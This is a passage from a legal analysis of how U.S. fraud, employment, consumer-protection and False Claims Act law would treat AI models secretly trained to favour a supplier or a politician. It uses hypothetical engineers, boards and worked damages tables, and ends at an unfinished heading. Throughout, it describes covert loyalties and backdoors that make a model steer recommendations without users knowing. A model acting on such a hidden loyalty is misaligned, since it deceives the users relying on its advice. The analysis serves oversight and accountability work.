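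Usage policies are less useful to a prosecutor because they mostly restrict what customers may do with the model. Disclaimers can help either side. "The model may make mistakes" warns customers about errors but not about deliberate bias, and in some settings it would make the bias look like an accident.

A company might have written all of this honestly before the board voted. At common law, people who learn that an earlier statement has become untrue generally have to correct it before the other party acts on it. Subscriptions renew monthly or yearly, so customers keep acting on the old description. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that a particular customer read the description, because the crime is the scheme to defraud.

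The staff who write the documentation may not know about the preference. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, a person who deliberately causes someone else to commit the prohibited act is punishable as if they had done it themselves. The team's innocence would therefore give little protection to a chief executive who secretly ordered the preference and let the team publish a reassuring model card.

### Would customers have cared?

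Materiality is the directors' best defense, partly because courts haven't settled how much it requires. Under the traditional test, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the defendant knew that this particular customer would. In *Kousisis*, the government proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the "essence of the bargain." The Court didn't choose between them because the defendants hadn't disputed materiality. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law on the point "deeply unsettled."

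The choice of test could decide a case about a general-purpose model. A hospital group that bought access mainly to compare suppliers would have a strong claim under either test. A law firm that uses the same model to summarize documents, and asks about office furniture once a year, might want to know about the preference but would hardly consider impartial furniture advice the essence of its contract. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they focused on customers like the hospital group.

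Vague praise such as "helpful" or "world-class" probably isn't specific enough to be material. A preference that only broke exact ties between suppliers might not be material either. Clear disclosure before purchase would defeat the charge, because it removes the deception. Customers' reactions also count as evidence of materiality. If most of them learned of the preference and renewed at the same price, the defense could argue that it never mattered much, though some might have stayed only because switching was expensive.

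Justice Thomas suggested in *Kousisis* that a requirement might be immaterial if violations were so common that the government must have expected them. A company could raise a similar defense if paid placement became normal in AI assistants and customers came to assume it. Justice Sotomayor replied that if nobody had cared about the requirement, the painters would have had no reason to hide their violations. A prosecutor would make the same point about the directors in the fourth version, who voted to keep customers from finding out. That point isn't conclusive, because companies also have ordinary reasons to keep commercial deals secret from competitors.

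## What can the employer do to the engineer?

The AI company can sue the lone engineer for hiding shares in the favored firm, because employees owe their employer loyalty. Prosecutors can't charge the engineer with wire fraud for that alone. In a suit over disloyalty, the company doesn't have to prove that the engineer broke into anything or that the model counts as damaged, and the lower civil standard of proof applies.

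### Loyalty and obedience

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees must act for the employer's benefit in everything connected with the job. They may not use the employer's property for private schemes. Unless the employer gives informed consent, they also may not take an outsider's money for something they do at work or act for someone whose interests conflict with the employer's. The lone engineer breaches the duty by using the company's chips and model to raise the value of a private shareholding. The paid engineer also breaches it by taking the favored firm's money. The company can usually recover that money even if it lost nothing, and it can sue the firm for knowingly taking part in the breach.

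Employees also owe a duty of obedience, which means staying within their authority and following lawful instructions. An engineer who ignores a written rule about changing the release version breaches this duty, even if *Van Buren* rules out an access offense. Judge Posner relied on agency law in *Citrin* when he held that disloyalty had ended an employee's permission to use a laptop. An employer that sues for the disloyalty itself doesn't need to show that it ended the employee's permission.

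### Forfeiting pay in New York

An employer normally recovers its losses from the breach, which may be small if it kept making money from the rigged model. New York's faithless-servant doctrine is harsher and makes a disloyal employee forfeit their pay. In 1977 the state's highest court confirmed that this applies even if the work benefited the employer or the employer can't prove any damage, as the law firm Tannenbaum Helpern explains.

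The Second Circuit's *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co* (2003) shows that a little dishonesty can be enough for an employee to forfeit pay. Rohit Phansalkar worked for a merchant bank that paid him a salary and gave him options and warrants. He also served on other companies' boards and, against the bank's policy, didn't disclose the fees and other pay he received from them, according to the law firm Katten (2010). The court held that he had forfeited all compensation after his first disloyal act, including what he had earned by working loyally.

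An employer can recover very large sums. Joseph Skowron, a former Morgan Stanley employee, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit insider trading. According to the law firm Orrick (2014), the judge in his criminal case sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to repay 20% of his pay from the period of the conspiracy, and Morgan Stanley sued for the rest. In *Stanley v. Skowron III* (2013), a federal judge in Manhattan ordered him to forfeit all his pay from that period, $31,067,356.76, minus the restitution he already owed.

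She notes in her opinion, which the case-law site Casemine reproduces, that New York courts use two standards for forfeiture and have never reconciled them. Under one, the disloyalty must substantially violate the contract of service. The lone engineer could argue that one hidden behavior among months of honest work doesn't go that far. Under the other, which dates from 1886, it is enough that an employee "omits to disclose any interest which would naturally influence his conduct." Shares in a firm that the model recommends fit that description well.

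Suppose the engineer works in New York for a salary of $360,000 a year, an annual bonus of $60,000, and company shares that vest at a rate of $40,000 a month. The engineer plants the supplier preference on March 1, and the company discovers it on October 31. In those eight months the engineer has received:

| Pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary (8 × $30,000) | $240,000 |
| Vested shares (8 × $40,000) | $320,000 |
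| Bonus, paid in June | $60,000 |
| Total forfeited | $620,000 |

In the earlier example, the company spent $38,000 on investigating and retraining, so the forfeiture is about 16 times its measurable loss. The forfeiture could be larger if the court decided that the disloyalty began when the engineer first worked on supplier recommendations without mentioning the shares.

The engineer would ask the court to apportion the pay and take only what was earned in the month spent rigging the model, or $70,000. New York courts have sometimes done this when an employer paid separately for separate tasks, but most engineers aren't paid that way. In 2009 a state appeals court refused to apportion the pay of school-district employees who had stolen repeatedly. It ordered them to forfeit all their compensation, "deferred or otherwise," according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Employment Law's "Hulk"-Like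 Superhero*. An engineer who rigs a model once and then keeps quiet is less clearly a repeat offender, though the company would argue that every month of silence was another breach.

### Why California is different

Many of the leading AI laboratories are in California, where employees owe a similar duty of loyalty but the law protects wages much more strongly. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers from taking back wages they have already paid. An employer that dismisses someone must pay the final wages immediately, and generally can't deduct a debt it thinks the employee owes. So the engineer in the example would probably keep most of the $240,000 salary, unless a court counted pay for time spent working against the company as part of the company's damages.

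The company could still dismiss the engineer and sue for its $38,000 in costs. It could also claim the profit on the favored firm's shares, because the Labor Code gives employers whatever an employee acquires by virtue of the job, apart from pay. Unvested company stock is the easiest compensation to withhold. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep restricted stock when an employee resigned before it vested.

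Employers can rarely avoid these rules by adding a clause that applies New York law, because employees who mainly live and work in California can usually cancel such a clause unless their own lawyer negotiated it.

### Contracts and trade secrets

A well-drafted employment contract makes a general duty more specific. If it requires staff to report investments in firms that the model might recommend, the lone engineer's silence is a breach, without any debate over what loyalty demands. An invention-assignment clause gives the company ownership of what staff create at work, which would help it demand the training examples and any private notes on how the hidden behavior works. The clause doesn't forbid creating that behavior, though. A confidentiality clause covers telling the favored firm how the model ranks suppliers, but it has little bearing on secretly changing the ranking.

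Trade-secret law has the same limitation. The federal civil statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, covers acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using one without consent. The engineer learned the company's training methods legitimately and disclosed nothing. A company could argue that applying those methods to a private scheme was unauthorized "use," and courts read that word broadly. But these claims usually involve a rival who exploits the secret. The main remedies, a court order to stop using the secret and payment for the lost advantage, don't repair a rigged model.

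Employers often have several claims under state law even if a federal computer-crime claim fails. Ruckert, writing as a Harvard law student, described an employer that lost its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim against Mike Miller, who had downloaded confidential documents before joining a competitor. The employer could still pursue nine state claims, including breach of fiduciary duty and misuse of trade secrets. But Miller had taken documents, which gave his employer more grounds for its claims than a changed model would.

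### The ByteDance intern

The closest real case involves ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. According to an internal notice described in UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, an intern who was unhappy with how his team shared its resources wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the training runs of one of the team's research projects. ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, that August. It said the sabotage hadn't affected its commercial products or its main language models, and it called rumors about the size of the losses "seriously exaggerated" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

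ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university. Tian repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern, and a person inside the company told reporters that this was partly why ByteDance sued. The company demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

The court found that Tian had breached his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to an October 2026 Bloomberg report summarized in ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*. Tian told Bloomberg he had been wrong, but described milder conduct than ByteDance had alleged. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers.

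The damages were one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and the loss of wages resembles New York's forfeiture rule. Tian has since raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million, and some of its ten staff also came from ByteDance. His success is only weak evidence against Banerjee's expectation that a researcher caught installing a secret loyalty would face severe consequences. Disrupting training runs is less alarming than planting a loyalty, and Tian was also the first author of an award-winning paper.

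### What a lawsuit can't do

Only the employer can enforce an employee's duty of loyalty. In the earlier example, business customers overpaid by a total of $60,000, and none of them could sue the engineer for disloyalty to the AI company. The company may prefer to dismiss the engineer quietly, because a lawsuit would reveal to every customer that its model had been giving rigged advice.

A large training run can also cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than an engineer could repay. A Beijing court faced the same problem in the case of an algorithm engineer who wiped 89 terabytes of his company's data and halted its model training. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison but ordered him to pay only 204,000 yuan, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

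Loyalty is even less useful as a safeguard when the chief executive secretly orders the preference. The engineer owes loyalty to the company, so the loyal course is to tell the board, but the chief executive can probably dismiss the engineer first. Most Americans work "at will," which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't specifically prohibit.

If the board has approved the preference, the company itself wants it, and the engineer's duties of loyalty, obedience and confidentiality all favor doing the work and saying nothing. The engineer may refuse only if the instruction is unlawful, which depends on the unsettled questions in fraud law, such as whether the company promised impartial advice and whether its customers cared. The engineer has to guess the answers and could lose their job by guessing wrong.

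### Protection for refusing and reporting

Many states limit at-will dismissal by letting employees sue over firings that violate public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by an employee who said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. The policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation based on one. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the same court found such a policy in federal aviation safety rules. The inspector who sued said he had lost his job for objecting that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. An engineer who objected to a rigged model would have no comparable AI safety rules to cite and would have to rely mainly on fraud and consumer law.

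California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees who tell a supervisor or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It protects employees who refuse to take part as well, but a state appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the activity refused must actually violate the law, so an engineer is safer reporting the preference than declining to build it. New York's courts don't recognize public-policy claims, but its whistleblower statute protects employees who refuse because they reasonably believe the activity is illegal.

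California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has, since January 2026, added narrower protections for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. A post-training engineer might not qualify, and a skewed supplier recommendation isn't a catastrophic risk. A safety team member who found a hidden loyalty that could help its beneficiary launch a major cyberattack would have a much better claim.

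The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect more people. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for two nonprofits that support the bill, that it covers current and former employees and contractors. These workers could report AI-related violations of federal law to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Employers couldn't enforce confidentiality agreements against them. An engineer who reasonably believed that the board's policy was wire fraud could therefore report it.

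The bill does not protect someone who simply refuses to carry out an order. It also leaves out violations of state law, even though most American AI regulation comes from the states. Researchers at outside organizations that test models under an unpaid partnership don't qualify, but they might be the first to notice a backdoor. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues worry that companies could defend themselves by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

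The bill also doesn't mention immigration status, although many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Much of their pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, where the median total is about $557,000 a year. The bill doesn't specify whether double back pay includes unvested shares, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options aren't wages. A senior engineer could win a retaliation case and still not recover much of what the dismissal cost.

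## Does consumer law treat customers as deceived?

Customers who overpaid because of a rigged model can't enforce the engineer's duty of loyalty, but consumer-protection law is meant to protect them. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, doesn't have to prove that anyone misused a computer or meant to cheat.

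Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or practices are likely to mislead them. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers do about the product. The FTC need not show that any particular consumer was deceived, according to Free Press (2026), a media-policy group. Half-truths count, as do claims that mislead only a "significant minority," according to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026).

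If the AI company advertises that its model recommends suppliers on merit, the board's secret policy fails this test. If the lone engineer added the preference, the company doesn't know that its advertising has become false, but ignorance isn't a defense to deception. The FTC could therefore sue the company even though it was a victim of the engineer's disloyalty. The agency would have much more reason to sue if the company had found the preference and kept selling the model.

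### What a company implies about its model

Many companies will never have promised to recommend suppliers on merit. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal published in July, would help cover these cases. Its premise is that AI companies' marketing implies that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. A company is therefore "likely to deceive" users if it steers outputs away from what they ask for or reasonably expect without adequate disclosure, according to a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The proposal excludes ordinary mistakes. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, one of its examples is a company "training a model surreptitiously" to distort factual answers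 for ideological reasons.

The FTC's examples concern left-wing ideology, but its reasoning also applies to commerce. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that users might also expect product recommendations to serve them rather than paid partners or advertisers. The supplier preference would violate that expectation.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence of what each company's customers understood. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. The proposal cites a finding that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they believe about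 training. He would limit the FTC's deception theory to claims that someone can verify, because requests for advice often have no single right answer.

His objections are stronger against an implied promise of political neutrality than against an implied promise that nobody has a hidden stake in a shopping comparison. A survey could probably establish the second promise easily. The FTC could also show that the model ranked suppliers on a basis customers didn't know about, and wouldn't have to prove that the favored supplier was a bad choice.

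### Rankings for sale and hidden software

The FTC's case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, followed that approach. LendEDU told readers that its rankings were objective and that payments from lenders didn't affect them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that lenders could buy higher positions. LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle and accepted an order that barred the company, its two founders and a third executive from similar misrepresentations. The FTC's theory didn't depend on whether the top-ranked loans were worse than the others.

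The Lenovo case concerned software that served someone other than its user. In 2014 the company began selling laptops in the United States with a preinstalled program called VisualDiscovery, made by the advertising firm Superfish. When a user hovered over a product on a shopping site, the program showed similar products from Superfish's retail partners. To work on encrypted pages, it placed itself between the browser and the websites, which weakened the user's security. Researchers publicized the security problem in early 2015.

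The FTC charged Lenovo with deception for not disclosing how the software intercepted traffic, and with unfair practices for installing it and leaving users exposed. Under the 2017 settlement, Lenovo had to get users' consent before preinstalling such software and run a security program for 20 years, with outside assessments. It also paid $3.5 million to 32 states.

The two commissioners disagreed about the advertisements. Terrell McSweeny wanted to charge Lenovo with deceptively hiding that the program would inject ads and disrupt browsing. Maureen Ohlhausen thought the ads and disruption were irritating but didn't make the software unfit for its purpose, so silence about them wasn't deceptive. On her view, the FTC would have to argue that a model with a secret preference is unfit to compare suppliers. That seems fair in the supplier example, but the argument would be harder to make about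 a model that customers use mainly to summarize documents.

### Which preferences are deceptive

A company that tells users its assistant puts partners first has a good defense against a deception claim, because the disclosure changes what a reasonable consumer expects. The disclosure must be hard to miss, and according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the FTC would not accept one buried in the terms of service. The more the assistant's behavior differs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would need to be.

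Shoppers who ask a retailer's assistant about batteries will hardly be surprised if it suggests the store's own brand, so that preference needs little explanation. They have less reason to expect a general-purpose model to recommend its maker's software. A 2024 FTC rule forbids a business to pass off a website, organization or "entity" that it controls as an independent source of opinions on a product category that includes its own. Nobody appears to have tested whether a chatbot is such an entity. If it is, knowing violations would carry fines.

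If the favored firm pays for its position, the recommendation is an undisclosed advertisement. In 2002 and 2013, FTC staff told search-engine companies to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones. An AI answer can mix the two in a single sentence, so it needs a clearer label.

A covert loyalty to an investor or a politician may involve no payment and no single answer that anyone could label. The deception test can still apply, because it doesn't require anyone to obtain money. If a company calls its model politically even-handed while training it to play down one senator's scandals, the FTC could argue that users would have chosen another product had they known. The test can therefore cover political motives, which wire fraud law largely misses. Disclosing the loyalty would hardly be a practical fix for the company, since few people would want an assistant they knew worked for the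 senator.

### When the company says nothing

Section 5's separate ban on unfair practices doesn't require a misleading claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The business customers in the example each overpaid only modestly, but the FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The customers couldn't avoid a preference they didn't know about, and the secrecy brought them no obvious benefit.

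Moriarty explains why an unfairness claim may be safer than a deception claim when a company has been silent. In *International Harvester* (1984), FTC staff argued that selling tractors implied they were basically safe, when in fact fuel could spray out and injure people. The Commission rejected that theory, saying that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits," but it did find the practice unfair. The 2026 proposal relies on a similarly broad implied promise and takes no position on unfairness.

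The FTC's unfairness standard is a poor fit for political loyalties. Under the agency's policy, emotional and other subjective harms ordinarily don't make a practice unfair, so reading slanted coverage of a senator probably isn't the kind of injury the standard requires.

### Is a slanted answer protected speech?

Several groups that commented on the proposal said a model's slant is speech, so the First Amendment prevents the government from correcting it. ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, compares AI developers to editors because they choose training material and set policies for answers. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said the government can't interfere with private platforms' choices in order to rebalance the views they present. It also cites *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), where a federal judge rejected a suit against a Chinese search engine accused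 of censoring pro-democracy speech. EFF (2026), commenting with two other organizations, argues that the First Amendment protects developers' design choices, the models' outputs and users' right to receive them.

These arguments have force if the FTC wants to decide which answers are balanced, but much less if it objects to how the company sold the model. Moriarty distinguishes statements *about* a model from statements *by* a model, and the proposal's legal analysis covers only the first kind. The Supreme Court has held since *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and ICLE itself accepts that the FTC may sue over false advertising. A company may therefore publish a partisan model as long as it doesn't sell it as neutral.

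The comparison to an editor also fails when a lone engineer adds the slant, because a company can hardly defend a slant it never knew about as its own editorial judgment.

Whether a remedy is lawful also depends on what it makes a company say. The government may require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, such as "The company's chief executive owns shares in this supplier." Sayyed warns that the FTC would be in a weaker legal position if it made a company describe its own design choices as "ideology." He also criticizes the proposal for treating undisclosed steering toward "equity" as deceptive while exempting safety refusals, which can equally keep users from getting what they asked for. A judge might see this difference in treatment as punishing one viewpoint.

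### Who pays, and how much

Section 5 is a civil statute, so nobody goes to prison for breaking it, and a company usually pays no fine for a first violation. The FTC can obtain an order requiring the company to stop, and breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

It became harder for the FTC to get customers' money back after *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker ran payday lenders whose terms suggested that a $300 loan would cost $390 to repay, when automatic renewals could raise the total to $975. A court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had used allowed only injunctions. The agency can still seek repayment under another section of the FTC Act, but generally only after winning an administrative case, and it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or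 fraudulent. It could probably show this if directors voted to hide a backdoor or loyalty from customers, but probably not if an engineer had deceived the company too.

Settlements still produce money for customers, though sometimes slowly. In 2019, the FTC sued FleetCor, a payments company, and its chief executive, Ronald Clarke, for misrepresenting fuel savings and charging hidden fees to small businesses. According to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026), the case ended with a $100 million judgment against both, and the FTC will use the money to compensate customers.

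Courts hold individuals responsible under section 5 if they took part directly in a company's deception or had authority to control it. That describes the chief executive who gives the secret order. It could also describe an engineer who carries out the board's policy, but the FTC usually names owners and executives as defendants. The conduct of an engineer who acts alone isn't a company practice in the ordinary sense, and a case against that engineer would be novel.

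All of this assumes that the FTC finds out. Researchers could take VisualDiscovery apart and see what it did. Deliberate distortion is harder to identify in AI models, which give different answers to the same question anyway, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the agency has no test for separating it from an honest mistake.

### State laws and private lawsuits

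Only the government can enforce section 5, but states have their own versions, and many let customers sue. ICLE notes that courts generally allow the state laws to operate alongside the federal Act.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label met this requirement, even though the locks worked. Customers who subscribed to an AI model because of a false promise of impartial advice could make the same argument. Users of a free version would need to show another loss, such as overpaying a firm the model secretly favored.

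Private plaintiffs under this law generally recover only what the defendant took from them. The AI company might have to refund subscriptions, but probably not the $60,000 that customers overpaid, because that money went to the favored firm. Individuals who bought the service for personal or household use can also claim damages under the state's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which business customers can't use.

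New York's General Business Law § 349 prohibits deceptive practices and doesn't require proof of intent. The practice must be aimed at consumers broadly, and selling a subscription to households would meet that requirement. An injured person can recover actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and a court may triple the losses up to $1,000 if the deception was willful or knowing. If 200,000 subscribers in New York had each been injured, the $50 minimum would total $10 million. State courts don't allow class actions to recover that minimum, but federal courts can. Many consumer contracts require individual arbitration, although those clauses don't bind the attorney general.

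### The FTC's position in October 2026

The FTC (2026) issued its proposal on a 2–0 vote, after President Trump directed it to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs." The comment period closed on July 31, and PYMNTS reports that the agency hasn't said when it will adopt a final version. Even a final statement would describe how the FTC intends to enforce section 5 and would not bind courts.

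The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern claims about performance. In a case finalized in January 2025, IntelliVision had claimed without adequate evidence that its facial-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. A false claim that a model has no commercial bias would be similar. The FTC has also backed away from some legal theories. It set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta cites that decision as a sign that the agency wants to avoid burdening innovation while still pursuing deceptive claims.

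On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency hasn't said it has found any violation. An unnamed source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the investigation would look at unfair and deceptive practices, and probably at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Nothing reported so far suggests that hidden loyalties are a target.

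The same source said that the FTC plans to send the companies formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. These inquiries could matter more for covert tampering than the policy statement does. If the FTC asked what a model was trained to favor, the federal criminal law against false statements to the government would apply to the answer, even if the hidden preference itself led only to a civil case.

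## What changes when the customer is the government?

The Federal Trade Commission protects customers in general, but the federal government has stronger remedies when it is the customer. It can sue for three times its losses under the False Claims Act, and it can exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. These remedies matter because agencies now buy the same general-purpose models as everyone else. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

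### Suing over a false invoice

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had cheated the Union Army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The Act is a civil law, separate from criminal fraud. A defendant who loses pays triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, set in 2025 at $14,308 to $28,619.

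Private people can sue on the government's behalf. A whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered, or 25% to 30% if the Department didn't take over. An employer that retaliates owes double back pay. These rules give an engineer who discovers the supplier preference a financial reason to report it, which the state whistleblower laws mostly don't. A court can reduce the share of a whistleblower who planned the scheme, and a whistleblower convicted for their role in it gets nothing.

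An invoice for access to a model will rarely mention loyalties, so the government has to explain what makes it false. In *Escobar* (2016), a teenager on Medicaid died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts counseling center where few of the staff had licenses. The center had billed Medicaid using codes that stood for particular services and qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be false by implication, at least when it makes specific representations about what the seller provided and omits a violation that makes those representations misleading half-truths.

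The violation must also be material, and the Court called that standard "demanding." If a contract for health care also requires American-made staplers, a provider that uses foreign staplers doesn't commit fraud simply because the contract makes the rule a condition of payment. The government's behavior is better evidence of materiality. If an agency knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, the violation probably didn't matter to it.

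In *SuperValu* (2023), the Court unanimously held that whether a seller had the required knowledge depends on what it actually believed. Pharmacies had reported their usual prices to federal health programs without counting the discounts that many customers received. They argued that their reading of "usual" was reasonable, whatever they had privately thought. If the directors of the hypothetical AI company thought their secret preference broke a contract term, an innocent reading of the term that a lawyer found years later wouldn't excuse them.

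The case closest in subject to the supplier preference is an older one about human advisers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired a consulting firm, SAIC, to advise it on recycling radioactive material, under a contract that barred conflicts of interest. The government said that SAIC had undisclosed dealings with companies that stood to benefit. In *United States v. SAIC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit accepted that hiding such a conflict could make the firm's invoices false. But it threw out the jury's verdict under the False Claims Act, partly because the trial judge had let jurors combine facts known to different employees to decide what the firm knew. At an AI company, the person who knows about the preference and the person who knows the contract terms may well be different people.

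### Insecure cameras and gene sequencers

Two settlements over insecure products are the closest precedents for a case over a flawed AI model. In 2019 Cisco agreed to pay $8.6 million over video-surveillance software it had sold to federal and state agencies. James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco partner in Denmark, had warned the company in 2008 that hackers could take over the system. He sued in 2011, alleging that Cisco kept selling the software without fixing it. Nobody claimed that a hacker had used the flaw.

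In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million. The Justice Department alleged that for more than seven years the company sold agencies systems with security weaknesses while falsely stating that its software met recognized cybersecurity standards. The Department considered the claims false whether or not any breach had occurred. The whistleblower, a former Illumina director, received $1.9 million.

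Neither settlement binds a court, since neither company was found liable. The theory behind the settlements would fit covert tampering well, because a company that rigs its model creates a defect on purpose, whereas Cisco and Illumina allegedly tolerated defects. But an agency can measure a product's cybersecurity against published standards, and there is no equivalent standard for how impartial a model's recommendations should be.

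### A worked example

Suppose the AI company charges an agency $200,000 a month for two years, or $4.8 million in total, and submits 24 invoices. The company states in the contract that the model contains no undisclosed commercial preferences, but its board knows that it does. If a court finds that the rigged model was worth a quarter less than the agency paid, the damages are $1.2 million. If the agency shows that the model was worthless, the damages are the full $4.8 million. The table uses the minimum penalty and assumes a whistleblower share of 20%.

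| | Worth 25% less | Worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $1,200,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Tripled | $3,600,000 | $14,400,000 |
| 24 penalties | $343,392 | $343,392 |
| Total | $3,943,392 | $14,743,392 |
| Whistleblower's share | $788,678 | $2,948,678 |

The lower figure is more realistic for the supplier preference. The SAIC trial judge had also told jurors to treat the firm's advice as worth nothing, but the D.C. Circuit said the government had to prove that the advice was worthless. An agency that mostly used the model to summarize documents received something of value. A model with a trigger that disabled a military system at a critical moment would be much closer to worthless.

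The company is liable in this example because its directors knew. In the lone engineer's case, the company bills the agency in good faith, and the engineer, who caused the false invoices, can't pay $4 million. The company could become liable if it found the preference and kept sending invoices. The chief executive's secret order falls between these two cases because the company may still be liable based on what its chief executive knew.

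Private suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Mizelle, ruled in *Zafirov* that whistleblowers who sue for the United States exercise executive power without having been properly appointed. Several appeals courts had upheld the arrangement, but Justice Thomas had questioned it in a 2023 dissent. The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal in December 2025. If the courts struck down private suits, the Justice Department could still bring its own, but it would lose many of its best sources. Whistleblowers started both the Cisco and Illumina cases.

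### Which contract terms would help

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Models should be truthful and objective when users ask for facts or analysis. They should also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can satisfy the second principle by disclosing the judgments, for example in system prompts or specifications. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

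A model secretly trained to protect one senator would violate the neutrality principle because the training was secret. A preference for one supplier isn't obviously partisan or ideological, so the government would have to argue that the model's skewed ranking of suppliers wasn't objective. Objectivity is a vaguer standard on which to base triple damages.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-26-04, telling agencies to carry out the order by writing its principles into their contracts and collecting documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from vendors. The documents may matter more than the principles, because if a vendor submits a misleading model card under a contract, its invoices could be false under *Escobar*.

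In March 2026 the GSA published a draft AI clause for its main purchasing schedule. The draft repeats the neutrality requirement and would let agencies use a model for any lawful purpose. It would also make contractors responsible for the developers whose models they resell, which is useful because many agencies buy models through intermediaries.

Agencies can also label a term as material to payment. A January 2025 order on diversity programs does this for compliance with anti-discrimination law. After *Escobar*, the label helps show that a term is material but isn't conclusive. A promise that nobody has trained the model to favor any undisclosed person or organization would be easier to enforce than a general demand for neutrality, because it describes what the vendor hid.

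### Excluding a supplier

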